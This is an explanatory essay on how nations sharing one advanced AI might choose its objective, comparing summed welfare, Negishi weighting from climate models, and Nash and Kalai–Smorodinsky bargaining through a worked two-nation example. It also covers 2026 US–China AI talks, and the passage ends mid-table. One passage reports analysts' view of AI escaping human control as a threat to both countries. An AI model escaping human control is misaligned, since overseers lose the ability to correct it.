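# Bargaining, vetoes and fair division as ways to set the goals of an AI shared by nations

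## What must nations settle when they share one AI?

If several states one day build or govern an advanced AI system together, they will have to agree on what it should pursue when their wishes conflict. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, describes two nations, "allies or adversaries", that must decide whether to deploy a single extremely powerful AI together. The two will want different things on some matters, and whatever the system does there will favour one nation, even if nobody planned it. They therefore need a way to specify how far the system follows each nation's principles. A couple who give their household robot contradictory orders face the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

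A shared AI is a system that acts for several states at once. Its objective, which some treaty proposals call its alignment target, is what its builders make it pursue. Critch assumes that engineers can already make an AI follow the wishes of one person, or of a group whose members closely agree. That problem is hard, and two governments could still want different things after it was solved.

Critch thinks it unrealistic to expect every government to immediately accept one ethical principle, and treats the choice of a shared AI's goals as a bargain because each nation could obtain its own AI instead. If the terms of the joint project attract only one side, the other will walk away and the shared AI will never exist. Even a just objective has no effect if a nation whose work the project needs refuses to sign.

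If two nations walk away from a shared AI and build separate systems, they may end up in an arms race, each hurrying to field more powerful military AI with less time to check that its own system is safe. Critch argues that this gives any institution that understands the risks a strong incentive to cooperate. He adds that the parties are more likely to give up and build their own systems if bargaining over the AI's behaviour is long and complicated. A rule for setting the objective therefore needs to be workable as well as fair, and nations may choose a cruder rule they can use this year over one that takes ten years to apply.

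Treating the question as a bargain also raises a moral problem. A nation that could do well alone can hold out for better terms than one that could not, so the shared objective favors nations that are already powerful. People who believe a very powerful AI should serve everyone equally will think this is the wrong place to start. Defenders of bargaining reply that a strong nation can leave whether or not leaving is fair. Approaches to setting a shared objective differ mainly over how much weight this reply deserves.

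### The terms of the bargain

In economics, a party's utility is a number for how good that party judges an outcome to be. A nation's utility can reflect anything it cares about, including its principles and people abroad as well as its own wealth and security. Critch assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, so a nation's utility can depend on how events unfold as well as how they end.

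Utility numbers have no common unit. Doubling every number on one nation's scale leaves that nation's preferences unchanged, so two nations that both score 50 may not be equally well off. Only some rules for choosing an objective require a way to compare the two scales.

Each objective the nations could give the AI leads to a combination of utilities, one for each nation. These combinations form the feasible set, and no treaty can achieve a combination outside it. Critch also assumes that the machine can draw a random number at the start and use it to choose permanently between two ways of behaving. The feasible set therefore includes lotteries as well as definite plans, and each nation values a lottery at its average utility.

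An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can improve it for one party without making another worse off. Negotiators who settle for anything less miss a chance to help one party without harming the others. But Pareto optimality is a weak test of a good agreement, because it allows agreements that no one would expect two nations to sign. Critch points out that an AI which maximises the first nation's utility and ignores the second nation altogether is Pareto optimal, since any concession to the second would leave the first worse off.

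The disagreement point is the combination of utilities that the parties get if they reach no agreement. Each party's part of it is its fallback, which negotiation manuals call a BATNA, short for "best alternative to negotiated agreement". Individual rationality is the requirement that no party ends up below its fallback. A treaty that fails this test would leave at least one government worse off than having no agreement, which gives that government a reason to refuse it.

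### Two nations and 100 units of capacity

A small example can illustrate these terms and help compare rules. Nations A and B can build a shared AI with 100 units of capacity. Its objective assigns x units to A's priorities and the remaining 100 − x to B's. A's utility is 2x and B's is 100 − x, so each unit is worth two points to A or one to B. If the talks fail, each nation builds its own AI. A, the stronger nation, then gets a utility of 80 and B gets 10.

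| Units for A (x) | A's utility | B's utility | A's gain over 80 | B's gain over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | −80 | +90 |
| 20 | 40 | 80 | −40 | +70 |
| 40 | 80 | 60 | 0 | +50 |
| 60 | 120 | 40 | +40 | +30 |
| 80 | 160 | 20 | +80 | +10 |
| 90 | 180 | 10 | +100 | 0 |
| 100 | 200 | 0 | +120 | −10 |

Every row of the table is Pareto optimal, including the top and bottom ones, because moving a unit between the nations always helps one and hurts the other. Pareto optimality excludes only waste, such as a treaty that leaves 20 units idle. Individual rationality narrows the choice further, because A will refuse any x below 40 and B will refuse any x above 90. Both nations gain if x is between 40 and 90, but at exactly 40 or 90 one of them is no better off than it would be alone.

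The shared AI could match A's fallback of 80 points with 40 units of capacity and B's fallback of 10 points with another 10. Half of its capacity is therefore enough to match what the two nations would achieve separately, and cooperation adds the other 50 units. One can think of rivalry here as destroying half the value of the technology, perhaps through duplicated work or haste. The nations must negotiate how to divide those 50 units, because Pareto optimality and individual rationality don't determine the split.

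The numbers are fictitious, and the straight-line utilities are a simplification. Straight lines imply that both nations would be as content to toss a coin for the whole machine as to share it equally. The toss would give A an even chance of 200 or nothing, an average of 100, and B an even chance of 100 or nothing, an average of 50, which are their utilities at x = 50. Hardly any real government would see the two options as equal. For most, the first units of capacity would matter far more than the last, so a graph of utility against capacity would flatten as capacity grew.

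The example is also easier to settle than many conflicts of principle, because nothing the AI does with B's units harms A. If one government wants the system to help it watch dissidents and the other thinks such surveillance is wrong, giving each a share of the capacity does not end the dispute, because the second government objects to how the first uses its share. A and B also both know the fallbacks for certain, whereas real negotiators would have to estimate them.

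### Three families of answer

Methods for choosing x, or its equivalent in a real treaty, fall into three families. Summing means adding up the nations' weighted utilities and having the AI pursue the largest total. Bargaining, or consent, means accepting only objectives that every party prefers to the disagreement point, and using a formula or a veto to choose among them. Dividing means at least partly giving up on a single agreed objective and splitting the AI's capacity or its benefits into shares that each nation can accept as fair.

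Summing and bargaining are closer in their mathematics than this makes them sound. Critch proves that an AI's way of behaving is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. The proof needs the lotteries: once the machine can randomise, the feasible set has no dents in its edge, and for every point on the outer edge there is some pair of weights that makes it a best choice. An outcome that two nations reach by hard bargaining can thus always be redescribed afterwards as the maximum of a sum. (The result uses each nation's own forecasts, and where those forecasts differ the weights have to shift as events unfold.)

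The two approaches therefore differ in where the weights come from. Someone who sums picks the weights first, perhaps on moral grounds such as population, and accepts the outcome they produce, while someone who bargains looks first at the outcomes and whether each party would sign. Weights that look reasonable in the abstract may still give a party less than its fallback, and Critch puts this first on his list of problems that a satisfactory framework for negotiation has to solve. He says his own theorem does not solve it. The theorem only narrows the negotiators' task to choosing a point on the edge of the feasible set.

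### Where things stand

No treaty sets an AI's objective. Proposals for an international AI project exist, but the United States and China develop their systems separately and compete openly. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in May 2026 to start talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), and the round planned for September was to be the first under the Trump administration. It took place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time.

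The visit produced an agreement to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House's announcement that both countries would now call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The official Chinese version, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes the same dialogue and channel but keeps the word "AI", and it sets the next exchange for November. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

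Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump told reporters afterwards that they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China's official summary had one line on the subject, about coordinating against security risks and keeping AI "always under human control". Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI at the same gathering, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

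US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim, saying the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. A week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how this would work. Thorbecke, writing on 1 December, called it "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff issues still unresolved.

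Both governments have something to gain from each other. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) described AI that escapes human control as a threat to both countries, though they disagreed about how likely it is. They also thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, because each country sees AI as central to its economic and military competition with the other. Thorbecke expects more from self-interest than from any grand accord, and points out that the Chinese leadership has its own reason to control autonomous machines, which could threaten the party's hold on power. This is an argument from individual rationality, in which steps that leave each side better off by its own standards are more likely to succeed than steps that require sacrifice.

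All these talks concern how two rivals might live more safely with separate AI systems. In the example, this means improving the disagreement point. Suppose a hotline and a few guardrails made separate development less dangerous, raising A's fallback from 80 to 100 and B's from 10 to 30. The values of x that benefit both would then shrink from between 40 and 90 to between 50 and 70. Safer rivalry would therefore leave less to gain from sharing, but it might also build the trust that sharing needs. The record so far does not show which effect would be larger.

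The talks have not addressed the objective itself. Two governments can both insist that AI stay under human control and still disagree about which humans should control it and for what purpose. At the September summit, Xi said that AI should serve "the well-being of the people", according to ABC News. A treaty on a shared AI would have to specify which people, and how to weigh one nation's well-being against another's.

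## What happens if the AI maximises the total welfare of all nations?

The shared AI could give every person's welfare equal weight, add it up across all nations, and make the total as large as possible. Under this rule of summed welfare, a year of good health counts the same whether a farmer in Malawi or a banker in New York enjoys it. Citizens get no extra weight if their government has missiles and data centres or threatens to walk out of the talks. The rule is the obvious alternative for people who think bargaining gives too much to powerful nations.

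Most people already reason this way on a small scale. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) imagined having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. Officials make the same kind of comparison when they ask which patients or towns would benefit most from public money. Maximising total welfare also tends to favour the poor, because an extra dollar usually benefits a poor person more than a rich one. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) recounts that many economists a century ago supported redistribution for this reason.

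### Harsanyi's argument for adding

None of this explains why a planner should add the utilities rather than multiply them or look only at whoever is worst off. The classical utilitarians, Bentham and Mill, had very little to say on this point, according to Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Harsanyi gave an argument for addition in 1955, now known as the aggregation theorem.

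The theorem has three premises, stated here for nations. First, each nation ranks risky prospects consistently, by their average utility. Second, the overall ranking, which the shared AI would follow, is consistent in the same way. Third, the overall ranking respects unanimity. If two prospects are equally good for every nation, they are equally good overall, and if one is better for some nation and worse for none, it is better overall.

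*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) shows how addition follows from these premises with very little mathematics. Its example uses fruit, but it works as well with nations. Suppose the AI could give A a cure for a common disease and B protection from floods. It might toss a coin and deliver both benefits on heads and neither on tails. Or it might deliver only the cure on heads and only the flood protection on tails. Either way, A has a 50% chance of the cure and B a 50% chance of the protection, so neither nation minds which method the AI uses. By the third premise, the two methods are equally good overall.

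The average value of "both" and "neither" must then equal the average value of "the cure alone" and "the protection alone". If "neither" counts as zero, the value of both benefits together is the value of the first plus the value of the second. And where a choice affects only A, the overall ranking has to agree with A's own, so A's benefits enter the total in proportion to A's utility numbers. The same goes for B. The overall value of any outcome is therefore

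overall value = (A's weight × A's utility) + (B's weight × B's utility),

with both weights above zero.

For a shared AI, this result means that if the nations' own rankings are consistent but the AI's ranking is not a weighted sum of theirs, the AI either ranks risks inconsistently or sometimes overrides a judgement on which all the nations agree. Either would be awkward to defend in a treaty.

Critics can still reject the theorem's unanimity premise, as the coin example shows. The first method always leaves the nations equal, since both get help or neither does, while the second always leaves one with something the other lacks. Someone who values equality for its own sake will prefer the first method even though neither nation does, and Greaves accepts that this is a principled reason to reject the premise. A defender of the theorem can answer that it is odd to call the second method worse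 when it is worse for neither nation. Greaves also mentions an argument that ethics should defer to people's tastes but not to their factual beliefs. For example, two governments might both welcome a gamble only because each expects to win, in which case their agreement would be poor evidence that the gamble is good.

### Weights and units

Harsanyi's theorem shows that weights exist but doesn't determine what they are. Greaves concludes that the theorem supports at most weighted utilitarianism, even if utility numbers do measure well-being. The weights are also easy to miss. Because the unit of each utility scale is arbitrary, anyone can build a nation's weight into its scale and write the formula as a plain sum of A's utility and B's utility. That sum looks even-handed, but it might give the welfare of B's citizens a tenth of the weight given to A's.

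Gustafsson and Kowalczyk close this gap with a principle of impartiality: two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This principle puts everyone on the same scale. Harsanyi reached a similar conclusion by imagining an observer with an equal chance of becoming anyone in society, who would rationally choose the outcome with the highest average utility. If the population is fixed, that outcome also has the highest total. But the observer could become any person rather than any nation, so populous countries would carry more weight than small ones.

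Maximising total welfare requires comparing well-being across nations. Negotiators need to know whether one change helps nation A more than another change helps nation B, but not which nation is better off to begin with. Many economists have held that such comparisons are meaningless because nobody can observe another person's satisfaction. Ng disagrees in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* and proposes the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive as a common unit.

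Harsanyi also thought that philosophers had greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing people's welfare, at least for ordinary goods and misfortunes. Comparisons can be mistaken without being meaningless. But he expected significant errors in judging people from very different cultures and social backgrounds, and he suspected that some comparisons of cultural enjoyment might be impossible. He thought few political decisions depend on these hard cases, but the choice of an objective for an AI shared by nations could easily depend on them. Officials can estimate what an extra dollar of consumption does for a household in each country, but it is much less clear how they would compare one nation's interest in public religion with another's interest in a secular state.

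Another dispute is over what the utility numbers measure. In Harsanyi's theorem they come from attitudes to risk, and the economist Amartya Sen objected that nothing links them to well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) describe how Harsanyi's theorems were first acclaimed as pathbreaking, then criticised by Sen as hardly relevant to social ethics. Adding utilities can rank outcomes differently from adding well-being. For example, two people with five units of well-being each have the same total as a pair in which one person has ten and the other has none. But if utility is the square root of well-being, the equal pair has a total utility of about 4.5 and the unequal pair about 3.2, so adding utilities gives priority to the worse off.

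Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" never referred to one exact quantity before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to make the term precise. That may answer the charge against him, but it doesn't help a negotiator much, because the term can be made precise in several ways, and these can lead to different objectives.

### The sum in the two-nation example

In the example of 100 units of capacity, if A receives x units, its utility is 2x and B's is 100 − x, so the total is 100 + x. The total rises with every unit that goes to A and is largest at x = 100, where A's utility is 200 and B's is 0. B's fallback is 10, so its government would do better to leave. A gets all the capacity only because each unit adds two points on A's scale and one on B's.

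Suppose B's officials had used a finer scale and multiplied all their numbers by three. B's utility would be 300 − 3x and its fallback 30. The total would then be 300 − x, which is largest at x = 0, so B would get the entire machine and A would get a utility of 0, below its fallback of 80. The new scale would move all 100 units from A to B, even though neither nation's preferences had changed.

Negotiators might try to avoid this by putting each nation's utility on a seemingly neutral scale, from 0 for its worst feasible outcome to 1 for its best. A's utility would then be x/100 and B's would be 1 − x/100, so the total would equal 1 whatever the AI did, and the rule would give it no guidance.

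These extremes arise because both utilities are straight lines. If each unit is always worth more to A than to B, the total is highest when A gets everything. With more realistic diminishing returns, A's utility might be 20√x and B's 10√(100 − x), which keeps the maximum values of 200 and 100. The total is then highest at x = 80, where the next unit would add the same amount for either nation. If B's utility is multiplied by three, the best x falls to about 31. The scale still matters a great deal, but neither nation ends up with nothing.

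A treaty could also keep the straight lines but maximise the sum only over outcomes that satisfy individual rationality, which restricts x to between 40 and 90. The total, 100 + x, is then largest at x = 90. The table compares the results, with B's utility always on its original scale.

| How the nations value capacity | Multiplier on B's utility | Best x | A's utility | B's utility | Who falls below fallback? |
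|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 1 | 100 | 200 | 0 | B |
| Straight lines | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | A |
| Straight lines, fallbacks protected | 1 | 90 | 180 | 10 | Neither |
| Straight lines, fallbacks protected | 3 | 40 | 80 | 60 | Neither |
| Diminishing returns | 1 | 80 | 179 | 45 | Neither |
| Diminishing returns | 3 | 31 | 111 | 83 | Neither |

Protecting the fallbacks prevents the worst outcomes, but A gets the whole gain from cooperation at x = 90. B's government would probably hold out for more, which would restart the bargaining. Diminishing returns do better in this case, but they don't guarantee B its fallback. If that fallback were 50 instead of 10, x = 80 would leave B below it.

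Economists sometimes defend a lopsided outcome on the grounds that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. A might take all 100 units and pay B in money. Stanton quotes Sen's reply that such compensation tests are "either redundant or unconvincing". The test is redundant if A really pays, because negotiators can judge the outcome with the payment included, and unconvincing if A only could have paid, because B has no reason to be satisfied with money it never receives.

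### How climate economists add up regions

No AI yet maximises the combined welfare of several states, but economists have done something similar with climate models for about thirty years. Integrated assessment models combine simple models of the economy and the climate to find the policy that produces the most welfare over a very long period. One of the best known, William Nordhaus's RICE, divides the world into 12 regions, each with its own economy, damage from warming and costs of cutting emissions.

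These models assume diminishing returns to consumption, so a dollar adds more to total welfare in a poor region than in a rich one. A model that maximised unweighted total welfare would keep moving income from rich regions to poor ones until incomes were equal. Modellers wanted advice on carbon emissions but were getting a plan to redistribute the world's income. One group, whom Stanton quotes, feared that climate change "would be drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

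To solve this, they borrowed a method from the economist Takashi Negishi, who had proved that the outcome of a competitive market also maximises a weighted sum of utilities, as long as each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility (the utility they would get from one more dollar). As Stanton describes it, climate modellers first run the model without weights and without any trade or transfers between regions. They then calculate each region's marginal utility in every period, use the inverse as that region's weight, and run the model again. Some versions repeat the process until the weights stop changing.

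Suppose people in a rich region consume $50,000 a year, people in a poor region consume $2,500, and utility is the logarithm of consumption. An extra dollar then adds 20 times as much utility in the poor region. But the rich region's Negishi weight is 20 times as large, so an extra dollar adds the same amount to the weighted total in either region. Moving money between regions no longer raises that total, so the model no longer recommends it.

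*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2026) gives two practical reasons why modellers adopted these weights. They thought large transfers between regions were politically unrealistic, and they wanted a single carbon price everywhere, which cuts emissions at the lowest monetary cost. Nordhaus has denied that the result is a moral ideal. He describes the maximisation as a way to compute what markets would do, and accepts that it has "no compelling normative properties" if the existing distribution is unjust.

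Stanton's main criticism is that Negishi weights freeze the current distribution of income between regions. A policy that is optimal under these weights is optimal only if income cannot be redistributed, but rich countries already redistribute a little through aid and debt relief. She also finds the method inconsistent. When the models compare the present with a wealthier future, they assume that a dollar means less to richer people, which is a reason to spend less on preventing future damage. They drop this assumption when they compare rich and poor regions today. Papers often describe the weights in technical terms such as "shadow prices", and Stanton thinks that many policymakers who use the results do not know the weights exist.

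Nordhaus's defence is reasonable when the model is used to forecast market behaviour. It is much weaker when a government treats the output as advice about what the world should do. A shared AI would go beyond advice and act on its objective, so a choice made for modelling convenience would become policy.

### What changes with equal weights

In simulations that he presented in January 2026 and revised in May, Lang used RICE to compare the usual Negishi weights with equal weights for every person. He allowed no transfers between regions in either case. With one carbon price for the whole world, equal weights raised the best price for 2025 from $25 to $29 per ton of carbon dioxide, or about 15%, and cut total industrial emissions by about 5%.

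The effect was larger when Lang let the price differ by region. Equal weights then produced a price of $338 in the United States, $32 in China and $5 in Africa. Rich countries cut emissions much more and the poorest regions cut them less, and global emissions were 21% lower than in the Negishi result. Peak warming was 2.6°C instead of 3.0°C.

Africa explains most of the difference in the single price. RICE treats Africa as one region, the poorest of the 12, and its Negishi weight in 2025 is about one-seventieth of the United States' weight. It also suffers the most damage from warming relative to its economy, and its population is growing fastest. Lang calculated which worldwide carbon price each region would choose if only its own welfare counted. Africa would choose $64, the United States $30 and Russia $7. Negishi weighting largely discounts the region that would choose the highest price,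 which lowers the result. When Lang removed Africa from the equal-weights calculation, the best price was nearly identical to the Negishi price.

Equal weights do not always lead to stricter climate policy. In a version with two regions, Lang proves that they raise the worldwide price if and only if the poorer region prefers a higher price than the richer one. If warming harmed poor countries less, or if they bore more of the cost of preventing it, equal weights would lower the price. He also shows, under some simplifying assumptions, that the Negishi price is an average of the regions' preferred prices weighted by wealth (he compares this to "one dollar, one vote"), and that the equal-weights price is approximately an average weighted by population ("one person, one vote").

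Other models suggest that the choice of weights may affect how countries share the work of cutting emissions more than it affects the global result. Gazzotti, Emmerling and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent inequality in economically optimal climate policies*, used a model with 57 regions and varied how strongly it penalised inequality. This shifted emissions cuts between rich and poor countries but left global emissions and temperature almost unchanged. One likely reason is that most regions in their cooperative scenario were already cutting close to the maximum possible. Chen and Shi (2022), in *How Cooperation and Competition Arise in Regional Climate Policies*, moved weight between developed and developing regions in a version of RICE, and neither group's welfare changed drastically.

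Lang's larger effect comes from one model, RICE, and he says that others might give different results. The rate at which RICE discounts the welfare of future generations also matters more than the regional weights. When he reduced it from 1.5% to 0.1% a year, the Negishi price rose from $25 to about $100. This rate acts as a weight between generations, and an AI that plans over long periods would need such weights as well as regional ones.

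None of these exercises required a government's consent. With equal weights and regional prices, rich regions consume less over the whole period, in present-value terms, than under Negishi weights, although every region gains after 2150. Lang does not test whether rich regions would also do worse than with no agreement. Gazzotti and colleagues modelled what countries would do out of pure self-interest, and found that most national pledges under the Paris Agreement were closer to that than to the cooperative optimum. Governments seem some distance from accepting a plan because it maximises the world's welfare.

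### Choosing weights for a shared AI

Climate modellers also have an easier problem than the designers of a shared AI would. They assume that everyone has the same utility function and that consumption is what matters, which settles how to compare welfare between nations. Every region loses if warming goes far enough, so even opposed weights can lead to similar global policies. But in the two-nation example, every unit of capacity that one nation gains is a unit the other loses, so the choice of weights determines almost the whole outcome.

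In the diminishing-returns version of the example, the total is largest when A gets x = 400/(4 + k²) units, where k is the multiplier on B's utility. A multiplier of 1 gives A 80 units, and a multiplier of 2 gives each nation 50. A negotiator who wants A to have 90 units can choose a multiplier of two-thirds. As Critch's theorem would suggest, every split in which both nations get something maximises the total for some k, so a treaty that told the AI to "maximise the welfare of all nations" would leave the split undecided until somebody chose k.

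Negotiators could choose k, the weight on B's utility, in several ways. Suppose A already owns 90% of the computing power that the two nations would pool. Negotiators could follow the climate modellers and pick the weights that make the existing 90–10 division optimal, which means multiplying B's utility by two-thirds. A would probably describe this as respecting property rights, while B would say that it makes a temporary lead permanent. Counting every citizen equally would give a different k, as would using the weights implied by a Nash bargain, but in each case the AI would be maximising total welfare.

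Stanton recommends that climate modellers publish their results with and without Negishi weights, so that readers can see how the weights change them. The same practice would suit talks on a shared AI, because few ministers would have a view on whether k should be 1 or two-thirds, but most would have one on whether their country should get 20 units of capacity or 10.

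## How do bargaining rules choose an objective?

A bargaining rule picks the outcome directly, so ministers don't have to debate welfare weights in the abstract. The best-known rule comes from the mathematician John Nash, who asked in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) how much satisfaction two parties should expect from a chance to cooperate. His examples included state trading between two nations and wage talks between an employer and a union.

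Nash assumed that both parties are highly rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. He also assumed that neither can affect the other's well-being without consent. That last assumption fits barter better than an AI race, in which one nation's separate project could well endanger the other.

His answer was to choose the outcome with the largest product of gains:

(A's utility − A's fallback) × (B's utility − B's fallback),

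looking only at outcomes that leave neither party below its fallback. In the example of 100 units of capacity, with fallbacks of 80 and 10, the product is (2x − 80) × (90 − x). It is 800 at x = 50 and again at x = 80, and it peaks at 1,250 when x = 65. A then has a utility of 130 and B has 35, which are gains of 50 and 25.

Maximizing the product means comparing percentage changes in the two nations' gains. At x = 80, moving one unit to B would raise B's gain by 10%, from 10 to 11, and cut A's by 2.5%, from 80 to 78, so the product would rise. At x = 65, a unit is worth 4% of either nation's gain, and no small move raises the product. The choice of scale doesn't matter because rescaling a nation's numbers leaves these percentages unchanged. If B's officials multiply all their numbers by three, B's gain at x = 65 becomes 75 and each unit is worth 3 points, which is still 4%. The same change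 moved the maximum of the unrestricted sum from x = 100 to x = 0.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap small possessions without money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 points to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so a planner maximizing their total points would have left it with Bill. The gains would then be 14 and 4, with a product of 56. The product rule selects the trade with the more even gains, although its total is one point lower.

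Nash found that if both parties value money in proportion to its amount, they should make the trade with the largest total value and then use a payment to equalise their profits. Suppose the points in the two-nation example were billions of dollars. A would take all 100 units, worth 200, and pay B 65. A would end with 135 and B with 65, so each would gain 55 and both would do better than at x = 65. Maximising the sum of the nations' values does not by itself guarantee compensation, but here the treaty would require it. This works only if the nations can put a price on what they want from the AI.

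### Four axioms, read as claims about states

Nash derived the product rule from axioms, conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet, and proved that it is the only rule that meets them all. He stated three of the axioms explicitly and built the fourth, scale invariance, into his definition of utility.

Pareto optimality is an optimistic claim about states. It supposes that negotiators find every joint gain and that no ministry at home blocks one.

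Scale invariance means that the outcome depends only on preferences, including preferences between risks, and not on the numbers used to record them. A government therefore can't get more by declaring that its stakes are ten times as high as its neighbour's, even if they are.

Under the symmetry axiom, both sides gain equally if the bargaining problem looks the same from each side. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill. For states, population, wealth and military strength therefore affect the result only if they change a nation's fallback or what the AI could do for it. Some later versions of the rule drop symmetry and give the parties unequal bargaining weights.

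The last axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the most disputed. Suppose the nations would choose x = 65 from the full range of objectives, and then a safety review rules out every objective that gives A more than 70 units. The axiom requires them to choose 65 again, because it is still available and they had already passed over the excluded options. Nash argued that two parties who see an outcome as a fair bargain should be willing to promise not to pursue certain other outcomes, and that this promise should not change the bargain.

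### Why the axioms lead to a product

The two-nation example shows most of the proof. The first step is to set aside the objectives that either nation would refuse. Scale invariance allows each nation to measure its gains in any unit, so A can use units of 50 points and B units of 25. Each nation then gains exactly 1 at x = 65. At every other split the two gains also add up to 2. At x = 80, for instance, A gains 1.6 and B gains 0.4. In these units the bargain is the same for both nations, so symmetry requires equal gains. Pareto optimality requires the largest equal gains available, which are 1 for each nation, at x = 65.

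This argument did not use independence, because the edge of the feasible set is a straight line. Usually the edge is curved, and rescaling does not make the set symmetric. Nash's proof again rescales the utilities so that the outcome with the largest product gives each party a gain of 1. No feasible outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, some lottery between it and the (1, 1) outcome would have a product above 1, which is impossible because 1 is the largest product. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set, whose solution is (1, 1) by the argument above. By independence, removing the extra outcomes leaves the solution at (1, 1).

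### Offers and counter-offers

A proof from axioms shows what nations should accept if they like the axioms, but not that self-interested negotiators would reach that outcome. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) models such negotiators as two parties who take turns making offers. They have a reason to settle, either because delay makes a deal worth less to them or because the talks might break down. Each version of the model has only one perfect equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither party could improve on at any stage of the talks. As the pressure to settle becomes very small, the outcome approaches Nash's solution.

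Suppose each refusal carries a 10% risk that the talks collapse and both nations fall back on their own AI. When A makes an offer, it needs to give B only 90% of the gain B would get by refusing and having its own next offer accepted. The same holds when B makes an offer to A. Only one pair of offers meets both conditions: A proposes about 66.3 units for itself, and B proposes 63.7 for A. If the risk is 1%, the offers are 65.1 and 64.9. Both offers give the same product of the two nations' gains, so as the risk falls, they converge on the point where that product is largest.

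This gives the rule some support that doesn't depend on anyone's sense of fairness. But Binmore and colleagues get this result only with "the proper disagreement point", which depends on why the parties want to settle. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of how agents with different values could compromise without communicating, Treutlein (2023) notes that a more impatient party, one that discounts the future more heavily, has a weaker bargaining position. A government facing an election might therefore get less than its 65 or 35 units, even with the same fallback.

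### The weights behind the bargain

Critch's theorem implies that Nash's solution also maximises some weighted sum of utilities. Each nation's weight is the inverse of its gain. If A gains 50 points and B gains 25, their weights are 1/50 and 1/25, so B's utility counts twice as much as A's.

In the straight-line example, these weights create a tie. A's utility of 2x plus twice B's utility of 100 − x is 200 whatever x is, so every split maximises the sum, including x = 65. An AI given only these weights could not determine which split the nations had agreed on.

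Diminishing returns remove the tie. With utilities of 20√x and 10√(100 − x) and the same fallbacks, Nash's rule gives A about 63 units. A gains about 78 points and B about 51, which implies a multiplier k of roughly 1.5 on B's utility. A machine that maximised the sum of utilities with that multiplier would also give A about 63 units. Diplomats could therefore bargain over the outcome, and engineers could build a machine that maximises the weighted sum using the k implied by the bargain.

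Treutlein argues for this order of work. One alternative is to put all the utilities on a common scale first, for example by making each party's numbers equally spread out, and then add them. In his example, two parties get 0 each without a compromise, and the plan with the largest rescaled total gives one of them 3 and the other −1, so the losing party would have no reason to take part. He also proves that parties who each control part of the resources generally waste some possible gains if they maximise different weighted sums. If two governments each ran half of a shared AI, they would therefore do better to agree on one set of weights for both halves.

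### Equal gains or equal fractions

The egalitarian solution gives every party the same gain and makes that gain as large as possible. In the example, 2x − 80 equals 90 − x when x is about 56.7. A's utility is then 113.3 and B's is 43.3, so each nation gains 33.3 points. Calling this fairer than gains of 50 and 25 assumes that a point for A is worth as much as a point for B. If B's officials triple their numbers, the egalitarian solution moves to x = 70, because B now needs less capacity to match A's gain in points. Using bigger numbers would therefore hurt B, although it would help B under summed welfare.

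*The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes a divide at the core of bargaining theory between Nash's rule, which treats utilities as numbers with no meaning beyond each party's own preferences, and the egalitarian and utilitarian rules, which need those numbers to measure something real, such as willingness to pay. Negotiators therefore have to compare gains across nations whether they choose to equalize those gains or to maximize their sum.

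Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule for two parties that avoids such comparisons. It gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain without pushing the other below its fallback. A could gain at most 100 points, at x = 90, and B could gain at most 50, at x = 40. At x = 65 each nation gets half of its maximum gain, so here the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the same as Nash's.

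The two rules agree here because the straight edge makes the acceptable outcomes a triangle. According to *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, every rule that keeps Nash's other three axioms gives each party at least half of its greatest gain on such a triangle, and here there is only enough for half each. The example needs a different shape for the two rules to choose different outcomes.

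### Should options that nobody chose affect the bargain?

Suppose A can use no more than 70 units, so its utility stops rising at 140. Nash's solution stays at x = 65, as independence requires, because that division is still available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to x = 58.75 because A's largest possible gain has dropped from 100 to 60, while B's is still 50. A now gains 37.5 points and B gains 31.25, which is 62.5% of the largest possible gain for each.

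| Rule | Best x | If B's numbers are tripled | If A's utility stops at 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, fallbacks protected | 90 | 40 | 70 |
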